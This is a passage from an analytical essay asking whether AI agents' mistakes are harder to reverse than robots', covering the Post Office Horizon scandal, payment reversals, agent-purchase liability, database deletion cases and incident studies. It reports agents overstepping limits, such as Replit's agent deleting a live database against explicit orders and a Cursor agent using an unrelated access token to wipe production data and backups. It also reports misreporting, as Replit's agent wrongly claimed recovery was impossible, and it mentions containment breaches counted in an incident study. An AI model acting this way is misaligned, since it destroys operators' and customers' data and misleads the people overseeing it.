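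Harjinder Butoy's case shows the limits of what a court could put right. Butoy bought a Post Office branch in Nottinghamshire in 2004. In 2008 a jury convicted him of stealing from the Post Office, which had alleged a loss of more than £200,000. He served about 14 months of a 39-month prison sentence. His wife took their three young children to live with his parents. The Post Office seized £51,000 of his money, and his father paid the £10,000 still due under a court order so that his son wouldn't go back to prison. Butoy went bankrupt, lost heavily on the sale of the building that had been his home and shop, and told the inquiry that he had not found work since.

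In April 2021, more than twelve years after the trial, the Court of Appeal quashed all of Butoy's convictions, so he no longer had a criminal record. But he couldn't get back the months in prison or his children's early years. The inquiry took this account mainly from Butoy himself, and the Post Office didn't challenge such evidence, so some details may be wrong. The dates and the outcome are in court records.

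Even people acquitted in court could not get their reputations back. Local newspapers usually gave an acquittal much less attention than an accusation, and many found that their neighbours still shunned them. Some people will go on believing a false claim unless the correction reaches everyone who heard it and is as convincing as the original.

Compensation has repaired part of the financial damage. People with quashed convictions can accept a fixed sum of £600,000 or ask for an individual assessment, and those who only lost money to false shortfalls can take £75,000. In the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, Williams said that the shortfall scheme had settled a high percentage of its smallest claims in full or nearly in full, and that some people who took the fixed sum had probably received more than they lost. The scheme handled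 large claims much worse. More than 300 people who had applied in 2020 were still waiting in January 2025, and Williams called the delays "egregious". Lloyd (2026) reports in *Post Office scandal* that by October 2026, 87% of claims had been settled and total compensation had passed £1.7 billion.

Some claimants died before they received full redress, and a few died before a court had cleared them. Their families can inherit the money. The inquiry recommended separate payments for close relatives who had themselves suffered serious harm. It also asked the Post Office, Fujitsu and the government to plan a programme of restorative justice, in which those responsible meet the people they harmed and try to make amends. These are sensible forms of compensation, but it is hard to say what amount would be adequate for a marriage that broke up or a parent who died thinking their child was a thief.

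In the Horizon case, errors that began as database entries became harder to undo, because each year that people trusted the entries added consequences outside the database. How much of this was a software error is open to question. The inquiry blames individuals and institutions at the Post Office and Fujitsu, and its findings support much of the argument that the bugs were easy to undo but the Post Office refused to undo them. If the Post Office had believed the first complaints, repayments and apologies might have settled nearly everything.

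Horizon therefore supports the claim that software errors can be harder to undo than robots' errors, but a single scandal, however large, can't show how often they are.

### Most wrong messages do little harm

Most misdirected emails have no serious consequences, so calling messages irreversible can seem to exaggerate the harm. If a colleague receives an invitation meant for someone with a similar name, they point out the mistake and both people forget about it. If a shop sends out the wrong opening hours, it can send a correction the same morning.

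The objection is right about severity. Nearly all the agent errors of this kind in Anthropic's report had little effect, and even some of Horizon's victims lost only tens or hundreds of pounds, which the Post Office could repay.

A follow-up message can correct a false statement, but it can't take back a disclosure. A shop that sends out the wrong opening hours can send a correction. If a dinner invitation goes to the wrong Sarah, she learns where her colleagues are eating, and no correction can undo that, though nobody minds. A misdirected medical record can't be taken back either, and that matters to the patient. Disclosures are often irreversible, then, but they don't often cause severe harm.

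A comparison of software agents with robots should count permanent errors by the same standard for both. If every email that nobody can unsend counts as a permanent mistake, so should every scratch a robot leaves on a floor, since hardly anyone will sand the boards to remove it. Counting only the emails would make software agents look far worse than robots.

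## Can a payment or a trade be reversed?

Money sent by mistake can be returned, unlike what someone has learned from a misdirected email. Payment systems do have a point of finality, after which their rules no longer let the sender cancel a transfer, but the money may still come back if the recipient returns it voluntarily or under a court order. Papers about agents nevertheless tend to treat payments as permanent, and *Revisable by Design* classifies a settled payment as irreversible.

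### From instruction to settlement

Suppose a firm's agent misreads a $900 invoice and tells the bank to pay the supplier $9,000. The bank uses FedNow, the US Federal Reserve's service for instant payments. If somebody notices the extra zero before the order goes out, the bank can simply drop it. After that, under the Federal Reserve Banks' *Operating Circular No. 8* (2022), the payment goes through four steps, normally within seconds:

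1. FedNow checks that the message really comes from the firm's bank and has the right format.
2. It asks the supplier's bank whether it will take the payment.
3. If the supplier's bank accepts, FedNow subtracts $9,000 from one bank's account at the Federal Reserve, adds it to the other's and notifies the supplier's bank.
4. The supplier's bank makes the money available to the supplier immediately.

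The payment becomes final in step 3, when FedNow records the two entries or sends the notice, whichever comes first. Nobody compares the payment with the invoice at any step. FedNow's security procedures verify who sent a message, and the circular prohibits using them to find errors in the message's content.

Instead of accepting or refusing the payment, the supplier's bank can take it without posting it to the supplier's account if it has reasonable cause to think the supplier isn't entitled to the money. The bank then normally has until midnight on the next working day to investigate. This might stop a payment to a suspected fraudster, but the bank has no reason to suspect an honest supplier who is about to be overpaid.

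Once the supplier has the money, the firm has to ask for it back. The Federal Reserve Banks (2026) require banks that send payments through FedNow to be able to send and receive returns. A return is a new message that moves money in the opposite direction, so in Gray's terms the settlement is a commit and the return is a compensating transaction.

### How long the sender has

Slower payment systems give senders more time to correct mistakes. The ACH network transfers salary and bill payments between American bank accounts in batches, under rules set by the association Nacha. A sender can reverse an ACH payment, but the reversal has to reach the recipient's bank within five banking days of settlement, according to Nacha. Nacha's *Reversals* (2021) lists the permitted reasons: a duplicate payment, the wrong account, the wrong amount, or certain date errors.

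These reasons cover mistakes in carrying out a payment. If an agent accepts a forged invoice and pays the stated amount to the stated account, none of them obviously applies. Even a permitted reversal can fail. According to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), the recipient's bank doesn't have to process it and may send it back if the account is short of funds. The sender's bank can also ask for a voluntary return. Under a rule in Nacha's *ACH Operations Bulletin #1-2024* (2024), in force since April 2025, the recipient's bank may refuse but must reply within ten banking days.

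Card payments are the easiest to reverse. In a chargeback, the cardholder's bank credits the customer and recovers the money from the merchant, who can contest the claim. According to Seamless Chex's *Visa Chargeback Rules 2026*, cardholders have 120 days to file a fraud dispute and merchants have 30 days to respond. Chargebacks work because merchants must agree to them before they can accept cards. If a merchant can't pay, the company that processes its card payments covers the rest.

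| Type of payment | What the sender can do after settlement | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Dispute the charge | Usually 120 days; up to 540 for some late deliveries |
| ACH batch transfer | Reverse it for a listed error | 5 banking days |
| ACH batch transfer | Ask for a voluntary return | The recipient's bank must reply within 10 banking days |
| FedNow or a wire between banks | Ask for a return, or sue | No right to cancel after settlement |
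| Blockchain transfer | Ask the recipient, or sue if they can be found | No right to cancel |

Trades are different because the other side has given something in exchange. US stock exchanges can cancel a trade if the price was clearly wrong and someone complains quickly, but they don't cancel trades merely because a firm made them by mistake. Knight Capital, for example, had to absorb most of the losses from its runaway trading software in 2012. A firm that can't cancel a trade can still make the opposite one. If the single keystroke in Li's example buys $500 million of shares by mistake, and the firm resells them for an average of 2% less than it paid, it loses $10 million plus fees rather than the full $500 million.

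### Citibank and Revlon

Once a payment is final, the payment system can't pull the money back, but the recipient may still owe it to the sender. Citibank spent more than two years in court over whether recipients had to return its money.

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, the cosmetics company, and passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send them $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them $894 million of its own money, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *In re Citibank* (2022). The easiest way to make the interest payment in Citibank's software was to enter the whole loan as repaid and divert the principal to an internal account. Diverting it required ticking three boxes, but the three people who prepared, checked and approved the payment all believed that one was enough. A warning then appeared that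 funds would leave the bank, but it didn't state the amount. The interest was supposed to leave, so the employee clicked "yes".

An employee discovered the error in a routine check the next morning, and Citibank began asking for the money back that afternoon. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned some $385 million. Ten other managers, acting for 126 lenders, refused to return about $500 million. They had a strong reason to refuse, because Revlon was in such trouble that its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. At that price, their lenders' claims might have sold for only $100 million to $150 million. Citibank sued within a week, and the court barred the ten managers from moving the money.

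The law usually requires people who receive money by mistake to return it, as Judge Park (2022) wrote in a concurring opinion. New York makes an exception for someone who is owed the money and has no notice of the mistake. In February 2021, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2021) applied that exception and let the lenders keep the $500 million. The sums matched to the penny what Revlon owed them, and the court found that they had believed, in good faith and with ample justification, that Revlon was repaying its loan early.

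On 8 September 2022 the appeals court overturned that decision and sent the case back. It held that the lenders did have notice of the mistake, and that they weren't yet entitled to repayment because the loan wasn't due until 2023. One warning sign the court relied on, according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), was that a company widely thought to be insolvent had apparently repaid a loan in full, three years early.

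Nobody reversed Citibank's wires. The bank recovered part of the money by asking for it, and 25 months after the payment it defeated the lenders' defence for keeping the rest. Its position would have been much worse if the recipients had been strangers who had spent the money, and the decision could easily have gone against it, as the first one did. No AI was involved, but an agent with the same permissions could make the same mistake, and the law on returning the money would probably start from the same general rule.

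### Changing a blockchain's ledger

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep copies of. Once those computers have accepted a transfer signed with the owner's key, there is usually no operator the sender can ask to reverse it. A court can still order the recipient to return tokens, as it can with dollars, but the sender first has to find out who the recipient is.

In 2016, the people who ran Ethereum changed its ledger to undo a theft. A thief had used a bug in the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, to take more than 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency. Fortune (2016) reported that there was no controlling authority to return the money, so a group of friendly hackers tried to steal it back, with partial success.

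The remedy that worked was a hard fork, a change to Ethereum's software that made the new version incompatible with the old one. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) explains that computers running the new software carried out an "irregular state change" on 20 July. It moved about 12 million ether, including what the friendly hackers had rescued, into a recovery contract. Investors could then withdraw one ether for every 100 DAO tokens they held, according to *Ethereum Block 1,920,000*, a page in Blockchain.com's record of the ledger. The fork kept the record of the theft and of everybody else's transactions and overrode only the theft's result, so it was not the full rollback that Fortune called it.

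Such a change is hard to organise. Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single entity could make the decision. More than 85% of the votes cast by ether holders supported the fork, and roughly 85% of miners, who added new transactions to the ledger, adopted it. The others didn't have to, and some kept the old ledger running without the fork, under the name Ethereum Classic, and declared their support for its "immutability".

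The rescue also depended on timing, because the fork moved the ether while it was still in a few known contracts. If the thief had already sold it to thousands of people, returning it to the investors would have meant taking it from those buyers. Waghmare and Sufi found a small version of this problem when restoring a saved file wiped out a colleague's later edits. The DAO had also held roughly a seventh of all ether, which gave many people a reason to act. Very few mistakes by agents will affect enough people to justify splitting a currency in two.

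### Lobstar Wilde's tokens

In February 2026 an AI trading agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger 52.439 million LOBSTAR tokens, about 5% of all those in existence. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) names the agent's creator as Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee. The stranger, a user on X, had asked the agent for 4 SOL (Solana blockchain currency worth about $300) for his uncle's medical treatment.

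DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* valued the transfer at about $250,000, while Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) valued it at about $442,000. The token's price was moving quickly, which may explain the difference. Neither figure measures the loss well, because selling 5% of a small token's supply at once would drive the price down. The recipient sold part of the tokens for about $40,000.

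Reports disagree about the cause. ForkLog cites a theory that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but misread a number and sent a thousand times too many. That would fit the amounts, since a thousandth of $250,000 is $250, close to what the man had asked for. The Bitcoin Street Journal instead blames a crash that erased the agent's knowledge of the tokens it already held, so it mistook its whole holding for a recent purchase. The blockchain confirms the transfer but not that it was an honest mistake, and the publicity may have helped the token, whose price later rose by about 32%.

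If the payment was a mistake, Pash had few ways to undo it. No bank could recall the tokens, and the recipient was a stranger known only by a username, who could have argued in court that he had asked for a gift and received one. This is about as close to an irreversible payment as a solvent person is likely to make, though the recipient could still have returned the tokens he hadn't sold.

### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

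Agents that shop for ordinary consumers mostly use cards, so their mistakes are easier to compensate for. These agents haven't made many purchases yet. In April 2026 Luke Gebb of American Express told Fortune (2026) that there had probably been as many press releases about agents' purchases as actual purchases.

Under Visa's current rules, the cardholder is responsible for the actions of a registered agent provider, as if the cardholder had made the payment. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) traces this to the 24 October 2026 edition of the rules. But Visa has no separate procedure for disputes about agents, so these disputes go through the ordinary one, where the merchant often pays. Chargeflow sells chargeback services to merchants and has an interest in emphasizing their risk, but the law firm Goodwin also concludes, in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), that merchants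 rather than financial institutions will bear the loss in practice.

The outcome of a card dispute depends on the cardholder's complaint. If they deny authorising the purchase, their bank typically bears the fraud risk when a verified agent paid through a card network's programme, while the merchant bears it when the agent entered a card number at an ordinary checkout. If they accept that the agent acted for them but say it bought the wrong item, the merchant loses the dispute unless it can show that the order matched the customer's instructions and the product listing.

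The company that runs the agent has no chargeback liability under the networks' rules. Under its terms for ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026, OpenAI doesn't decide or fund refunds unless the law requires it to. The user approves the merchant, items, price and delivery details before each purchase. This should prevent some errors, but it also makes the remaining ones harder to blame on the agent.

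American Express plans to cover some of these errors itself. Its *The next generation of commerce* describes a future benefit that will protect eligible US cardholders if a registered agent departs from a purchase intent they have confirmed. The customer must first try to return the item, and the company may reject claims where the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" hotel.

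The hardest cases arise when the agent follows every instruction and still buys something useless. TinyFish, a company that makes web agents, repeats an example from lawyers at Goodwin in which an agent books a flight on the right route and within budget, but with a one-hour connection during which the passenger has to clear customs and recheck bags. The merchant supplied what the agent ordered, so the cardholder will probably have to pay for the ticket. Worldpay, a payment processor, considers it largely unresolved how liability is divided when a dispute goes beyond plain fraud.

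Legislation doesn't settle whether an agent's mistaken purchase can be reversed. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* finds no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK written for agents' purchases. US credit-card rules limit a cardholder's liability for "unauthorized" use, meaning use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority. A person who gives an agent a card and a shopping list has arguably given it that authority, but regulators haven't yet confirmed this.

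Businesses have less protection when their agents send wires. Goodwin explains that a payment order generally binds the customer, even if nobody authorised it, if the bank follows an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. So if a company's agent has the right credentials and pays the wrong account, the company will usually have to recover the money from the recipient, as Citibank did.

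### Money can be replaced

Money is fungible, so any dollar can replace a lost one. Any other $500 million would have made Citibank whole, and a refund is worth the same to a shopper whether it comes from the merchant, the bank or American Express. A lost payment can therefore be fully compensated for if someone liable for it can be identified and can afford to pay. *Revisable by Design* is too strict when it classes settled payments as impossible to compensate for, although that label may fit a transfer to an anonymous wallet.

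A refund won't always repair the consequences. If an agent sends a family's rent to the wrong account and the money comes back two months later, the family may already have lost the flat. A small firm that can't pay its staff while it waits for a court ruling may close before it gets its money back. These losses come from the delay, and a quick loan or an understanding landlord could prevent many of them.

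Payments are therefore weaker evidence than disclosures for the claim that software agents' errors are harder to undo than robots' errors. A mistaken payment is more like the dropped cup, which the owner can usually replace.

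## Can deleted data and systems be restored?

Unlike lost money, a lost customer list can be replaced only with a copy. Undoing a deletion therefore depends mostly on which copies existed beforehand and who could access them. In the first hours after a deletion, victims and reporters often don't know whether a usable copy exists, so a loss they describe as permanent may turn out to be reversible.

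### What deletion does

When someone deletes a file, the computer usually removes the file's name from the folder and marks the space as free, but leaves the contents on the disk until something overwrites them. Someone who deletes the wrong photographs from a memory card should stop using the card, because recovery software may still find the pictures. This works less well on the solid-state drives in most new computers, which may erase freed space soon after a deletion.

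Many programs postpone even this step. An email program moves a deleted message to a bin, and a shop's database may only tick a "deleted" box on a customer's record so that staff no longer see it. Engineers call this a soft delete. Moving the message back or unticking the box restores the data exactly, as long as nobody has emptied the bin or erased the record.

Agents often use commands that delete files without first moving them to the recycle bin. Similarly, a person who deletes a database on a hosting company's website may see a warning and have a couple of days to reconsider, but a program that sends the same instruction directly to the company's servers may get neither.

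### Snapshots, logs and backups

If the data is really gone, someone has to restore it from a copy. A snapshot is the kind of copy that takes the least time and storage to make. If a disk holds 1,000 blocks of data, the system takes a snapshot by recording which blocks make up the disk at that moment, without copying them. If a program then changes ten blocks, the system keeps the old versions as well as the new ones. The snapshot now consists of the ten old blocks and the 990 unchanged blocks that the live disk still uses.

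Copy-on-write makes snapshots quick and saves space, but a snapshot that shares most of its blocks with the live disk is not an independent copy. The hosting company Railway offers this kind of snapshot for volumes, the units of storage that hold customers' databases. Its *Backups* documentation page lists a limitation near the end: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups."

A copy made at midnight also lacks everything that happened after midnight. On average, a deletion at a random moment destroys half the interval between copies, or twelve hours of work with daily copies. Point-in-time recovery reduces this loss by using the kind of log that Gray described. Suppose an agent deletes a table at 14:07:30. An engineer loads the midnight copy and replays the logged changes up to 14:07:29. If the log survived, the company loses almost nothing from before the deletion.

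A company can protect the copies from the agent by keeping them in an account that the agent's password or key doesn't open. If each of three copies has a 1% chance of being lost in a given year, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three that year is one in a million. But if a single key can delete all three, the chance is at least as high as the chance that somebody misuses that key. Although extra copies make leaked data harder to contain, they make deleted data easier to recover, provided that no single mistake can delete them all.

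### Why restoration fails

Some data is never backed up, and a backup can cover only part of a system. In August 2026, staff at a hospital trust in Nottingham ran a set of instructions without changing one setting and overwrote 11 years of maternity records. No AI agent was involved. Heaton (2026) explains in *The backup that saved the data and lost the evidence* that the trust restored the notes, observations and test results that doctors needed, but not the full history of who had looked at them. The trust may therefore be unable to tell a patient whether a particular employee read her file during those years.

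In other cases, the command that deleted the data also deleted the backups. In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, update a website. He says in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata, that the update deleted two and a half years of students' homework and projects, along with all the automatic snapshots. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which led the software to treat the live system as safe to delete. Amazon's support staff helped restore the database in about 24 hours, after Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added 10% to his bill.

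Backups also expire. *Preserving Data* (way0utwest, 2026) gives the default backup retention for two widely used cloud databases as seven days on Microsoft's Azure SQL and one or seven days on Amazon's RDS, depending on how the customer set it up. Replit keeps seven days of history for live databases on its cheaper plan and 28 days on its more expensive ones (*Data recovery*). If an agent deletes one customer's records on 1 March and nobody opens them until 20 March, a seven-day history goes back only to 13 March, so the records can't be restored from it, though they could be from a 28-day history. A deletion that takes a whole website offline is easier to recover from in this respect, because somebody notices within minutes.

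Even a complete and recent copy can be awkward to use if restoring it would erase later work, as Waghmare and Sufi found with files and databases. According to Replit's instructions, as quoted by The Stack, going back to a checkpoint discards every later change, including the user's own edits. Restoring only the live database avoids some of this, but the database and the app's code may then date from different moments and no longer be compatible. Railway restores a snapshot to a new volume and keeps the old one, so an engineer can copy later work across, which takes time but loses less.

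An owner also needs the authority to retrieve the copy. way0utwest writes that an American public broadcaster nearly lost most of its archive when the company managing its storage stopped responding. The data was intact in a data centre, but the broadcaster had to sue to get it.

### How four reported deletions ended

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent then deleted the live database, even though Lemkin had told it repeatedly, in capital letters, to change nothing. SaaStr says the losses included 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 of companies. At the time, Replit used one database for both testing and live data, so a command run during development could destroy real records.

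When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent wrongly replied that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. LatestLY reproduces a post from 18 July in which he reports that the rollback had worked. The agent couldn't consult Replit's documentation, which described the rollback function, but Replit has since given it access. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have abandoned a usable copy of the database.

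Lemkin may have lost working time despite the recovery. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports a loss of around 100 hours, but SaaStr gives a similar figure for the time spent building the app before the deletion, so it's unclear how many of those hours were lost because of the deletion.

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found a mismatch in login details while working in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also gave the agent permission to delete live data. With one command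 to Railway, which hosted the database, the agent deleted the database and the backups on the same volume in nine seconds.

The newest copy Crane could use was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the rest.

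Crane's post, which attracted more than 6.8 million views, ends before Railway restored the database on Sunday. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, the recovery took only 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive had been in touch with Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

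Railway had a second set of backups. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, including those who haven't set up their own. Crane evidently hadn't known he could count on them. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the older command the agent used took effect at once. Railway has since added the delay to that command too.

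A developer who lost a database on 28 July 2026 recovered less. The developer had given Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes how the agent used Prisma, a tool that manages database structure, to compare the current structure with a saved plan. The comparison needs a "shadow" database, a temporary one that Prisma empties and rebuilds, and the agent gave Prisma the address of the live database to use as the shadow.

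Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from an outdated plan. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, disappeared because the plan didn't include them. Backups covered part of the loss, and the developer found other data elsewhere. According to the AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page, most of the content was later "recovered or rebuilt". Rebuilding means writing the content again, which a developer can do for product descriptions but only the users can do for lost reviews. Two days after the accident, Madden (2026) announced in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that the next version of Prisma would have no shadow database.

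The most recent case probably involved no agent. On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of the reality competition *The Challenge Sverige*. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) repeated the claim that hundreds of days of work had gone, but the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated, blamed human error and a failed backup, and found that AI had played no part.

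The editors can't restore the lost edit, but the raw footage survived, so they can cut the season again. The new edit won't be ready for the planned premiere on 22 November, so TV4 has moved the launch to 2027.

| Case | Deleted data | How fast | What survived, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Live database with about 2,400 records | Seconds, by the agent's account | The database, because Replit had saved checkpoints |
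| PocketOS, April 2026 | Live database and the backups on the same volume | 9 seconds | Apparently everything, because the host kept copies at another site |
| Personal website, July 2026 | All 22 tables of the live database | About 10 minutes | Part of the data, in backups and other sources; the developer rebuilt more |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 (human error, according to TV4) | Finished edit of a season | Not reported | Raw footage only, because the backup of the edit failed |

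In three of the four cases, the first account was wrong about something important. The Replit agent's reply and Crane's post both made the loss look more permanent than it was, and *Aftonbladet*'s sources seem to have named the wrong culprit. Such errors can persist after they are corrected. Almost six months after PocketOS got its data back, Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, still said that an agent had "basically wiped out a person's entire company" in an April incident, apparently the PocketOS one.

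### Code Spaces and UniSuper

Two older cases, neither of which involved an AI agent, show how much depends on who can delete the backups.

Code Spaces stored source code for other companies. In June 2014 an intruder got into the control panel of its Amazon cloud account and demanded money. Staff changed the passwords to regain control, but the intruder had already created extra logins and began deleting things. Within about twelve hours most of the company's data, machine settings and backups were gone, including the backups it called offsite. Distance didn't protect the offsite backups because the intruder could delete them remotely. Some customers' projects survived, and Code Spaces helped to export them. The company then closed, saying it couldn't afford to repair the damage and refund its customers.

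UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, lost much of its computer system in May 2024. A year earlier, Google employees had left one setting blank when they set up the fund's private cloud, a group of servers reserved for one customer. Google's software filled in a default term of one year and deleted the private cloud when the term ended. UniSuper had duplicates in two locations in case one of them failed, but the deletion removed both. UniSuper got no warning because Google's system sent warnings only when a customer had asked for a deletion.

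Google explained that it had deleted one private cloud used by UniSuper and that UniSuper's account was unaffected, although early reports said the whole account had been deleted. UniSuper and Google said in a joint statement that UniSuper's backups with another provider had limited the data loss. Google later added that backups in its own storage service had survived and also helped. Even so, members couldn't log in to their accounts for about a week.

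Code Spaces and UniSuper had both made several copies of their data. An intruder with the right login could delete nearly all of Code Spaces' copies, but UniSuper kept some of its copies outside Google, where no fault inside Google could affect them. An agent with a powerful access token could do much the same damage as that intruder by mistake. PocketOS got its data back only because its token couldn't reach Railway's other site.

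### What a full restore leaves unrepaired

Deletion, then, is usually irreversible only when people made poor arrangements beforehand for keeping copies or for who had the authority to use them. Even a good backup may miss the last few minutes of work, however, and some owners deliberately keep few copies because each one could leak. But the precautions are often cheap and ordinary. In November 2026, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages, and the professor recovered them from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*.

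An operator can copy a database before an agent touches it, so deletion is weaker evidence than disclosure for the claim that software agents' errors are harder to undo than robots' errors. We have to look at statistics on recovery to learn whether operators actually make these copies.

Restoring a database doesn't reverse the harm caused while it was unavailable. PocketOS's customers still failed to hand over Saturday's cars on time, and some of the people who wanted them may have rented from a competitor. UniSuper's members couldn't see their pensions for a week, which was probably only an annoyance for most of them. If a hospital lost its allergy records for a week, a doctor might prescribe penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it, and recovering the records wouldn't undo the reaction.

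## How often are agents' mistakes permanent?

No published study seems to have measured how often agents' mistakes are permanent in ordinary use. Researchers have counted how many reported mistakes were permanent, and the highest share they found was 40%, for mistakes that damaged files. Public reports also suggest that many operators don't back up their data before giving an agent access to it.

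### Damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents misusing files on a user's computer. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, which are mostly bug reports that users file with a program's developers. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the agent correctly carried out a destructive request.

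Their percentages on recovery cover fewer than 290 reports. They set aside 83 that described a weakness without any demonstrated harm, which left 207. In 27 of those, nobody could tell whether the damage was recoverable. The remaining 180 divide as follows, with the counts worked out from the percentages:

| Outcome | Share | Reports (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, for example with a version-control command | 31% | 56 |
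| Recoverable with effort, for example from backups | 29% | 52 |
| Partly lost | 17% | 31 |
| Wholly lost | 23% | 41 |

The 40% is about 72 reports. The share would be 35% if all 27 unclear cases were recoverable and 48% if none were.

The sample has other weaknesses. The 207 reports include 49 exploits, which are demonstrations of attacks, and some of these may not have harmed any user. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label the rest and reviewed its labels. Many reports are one person's account. If that person wrote it in the first hours and later found a backup, the loss may still count as permanent.

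The study helps explain why attempts to undo agents' mistakes so often fail. Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, three of the most widely reported agents, record the changes they make with their own editing tools, so users can reverse them. But they don't record changes they make through shell commands, which are typed instructions that run other programs. Shell commands caused 65% of the damage in the reports.

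"Lost" in this study means that nobody could restore the files, which is a looser test than irreversibility. In one report, an agent's Git command destroyed a day of uncommitted work. The programmer can rewrite the code, which may be adequate compensation. In another, an agent reorganising 110 legal documents in iCloud, Apple's online storage, copied the empty placeholders on the user's computer and then deleted the originals. Nobody can rewrite a signed contract from memory. Zhong and colleagues also describe a leaked credential as inherently irreversible, although its owner can usually replace it. Therefore, probably fewer than 40% of the reports involve strictly irreversible harm.

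### Whether recovery tools work

*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examines what happens when people use the recovery tools that come with agents. It covers 38 agent products and 12 research prototypes, and eight kinds of recovery tool, from undo buttons to activity logs. For the 38 products, it found 128 public reports of people using these tools. The user recovered fully in 19 cases, partly in 54 and not at all in 45, and the outcome was unclear in the other 10.

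| Mechanism | Reports | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Undo or rollback | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Logs of what the agent did | 25 | 7 |
| Retries, sandboxes and validation checks | 39 | 3 |

Rollback sometimes removed too much or too little. A user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own uncommitted work with it, much as we would expect from Waghmare and Sufi's tests. A user of Kilo Code, another coding agent, found that "revert" undid the main agent's edits but not those of the sub-agents it had started. Logs worked better, with no outright failures, because people could use them to see what had happened and repair it themselves.

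A failed recovery doesn't always make a mistake permanent, though. Many of these mechanisms deal with interrupted work. If a long task crashes and won't resume, the user loses time but can often start again. Some of the reported problems were milder, such as a session that resumed without its settings. The 45 failures therefore can't be added to Zhong and colleagues' 72 losses or compared with them directly.

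The 128 reports are also not a sample of all the times people used these tools. Hapuarachchi kept one result for each mechanism in each product, based on the strongest evidence available, so an undo button counts once no matter how many people have used it. Ninety-eight of the results rest only on GitHub issues, which people file when something breaks. Hapuarachchi warns against reading the outcomes as a failure rate.

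Two AI systems coded the evidence separately, and AI agents settled the differences. In 35 cases, both systems recorded that someone had used a mechanism but recorded different outcomes. Hapuarachchi then checked every final label, but no second person coded the reports independently.

None of the 38 products offered compensating actions for effects in outside systems. Two, Langflow and Letta, could clean up their own records when a later step failed, but that doesn't cancel a booking or recall a payment. Compensation had been tested in three of the research prototypes, but the study found no reports of anyone relying on it in real work. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed compensating transactions nearly forty years ago, yet an agent that books the wrong flight probably still has no built-in way to reverse the booking. The traveller can still ring the airline, so the missing feature makes the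 mistake harder to fix, but not irreversible.

### Harm that happened and harm that someone demonstrated

Incident collections that cover more than files show which kinds of harm people report. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compiled ROGUE-AI, a set of 199 agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Only 72 did harm outside a test or demonstration. Another 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on released products, 28 came from AI companies' own evaluations, and 10 from reports on attack campaigns.

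Data loss was the most common harm in the 72 real-world cases, occurring in 32. Another 10 cases were disclosures, and 10 were containment breaches, in which an agent escaped the environment meant to confine it. Sixty-two of the 72 cases involved no attacker.

Wang and colleagues labelled each incident's setting, cause and type of harm, but not whether anyone could undo the harm, so data in an incident labelled "data loss" may have been recovered. The collection includes the Replit deletion and Alexey Grigorev's, and both owners got their data back.

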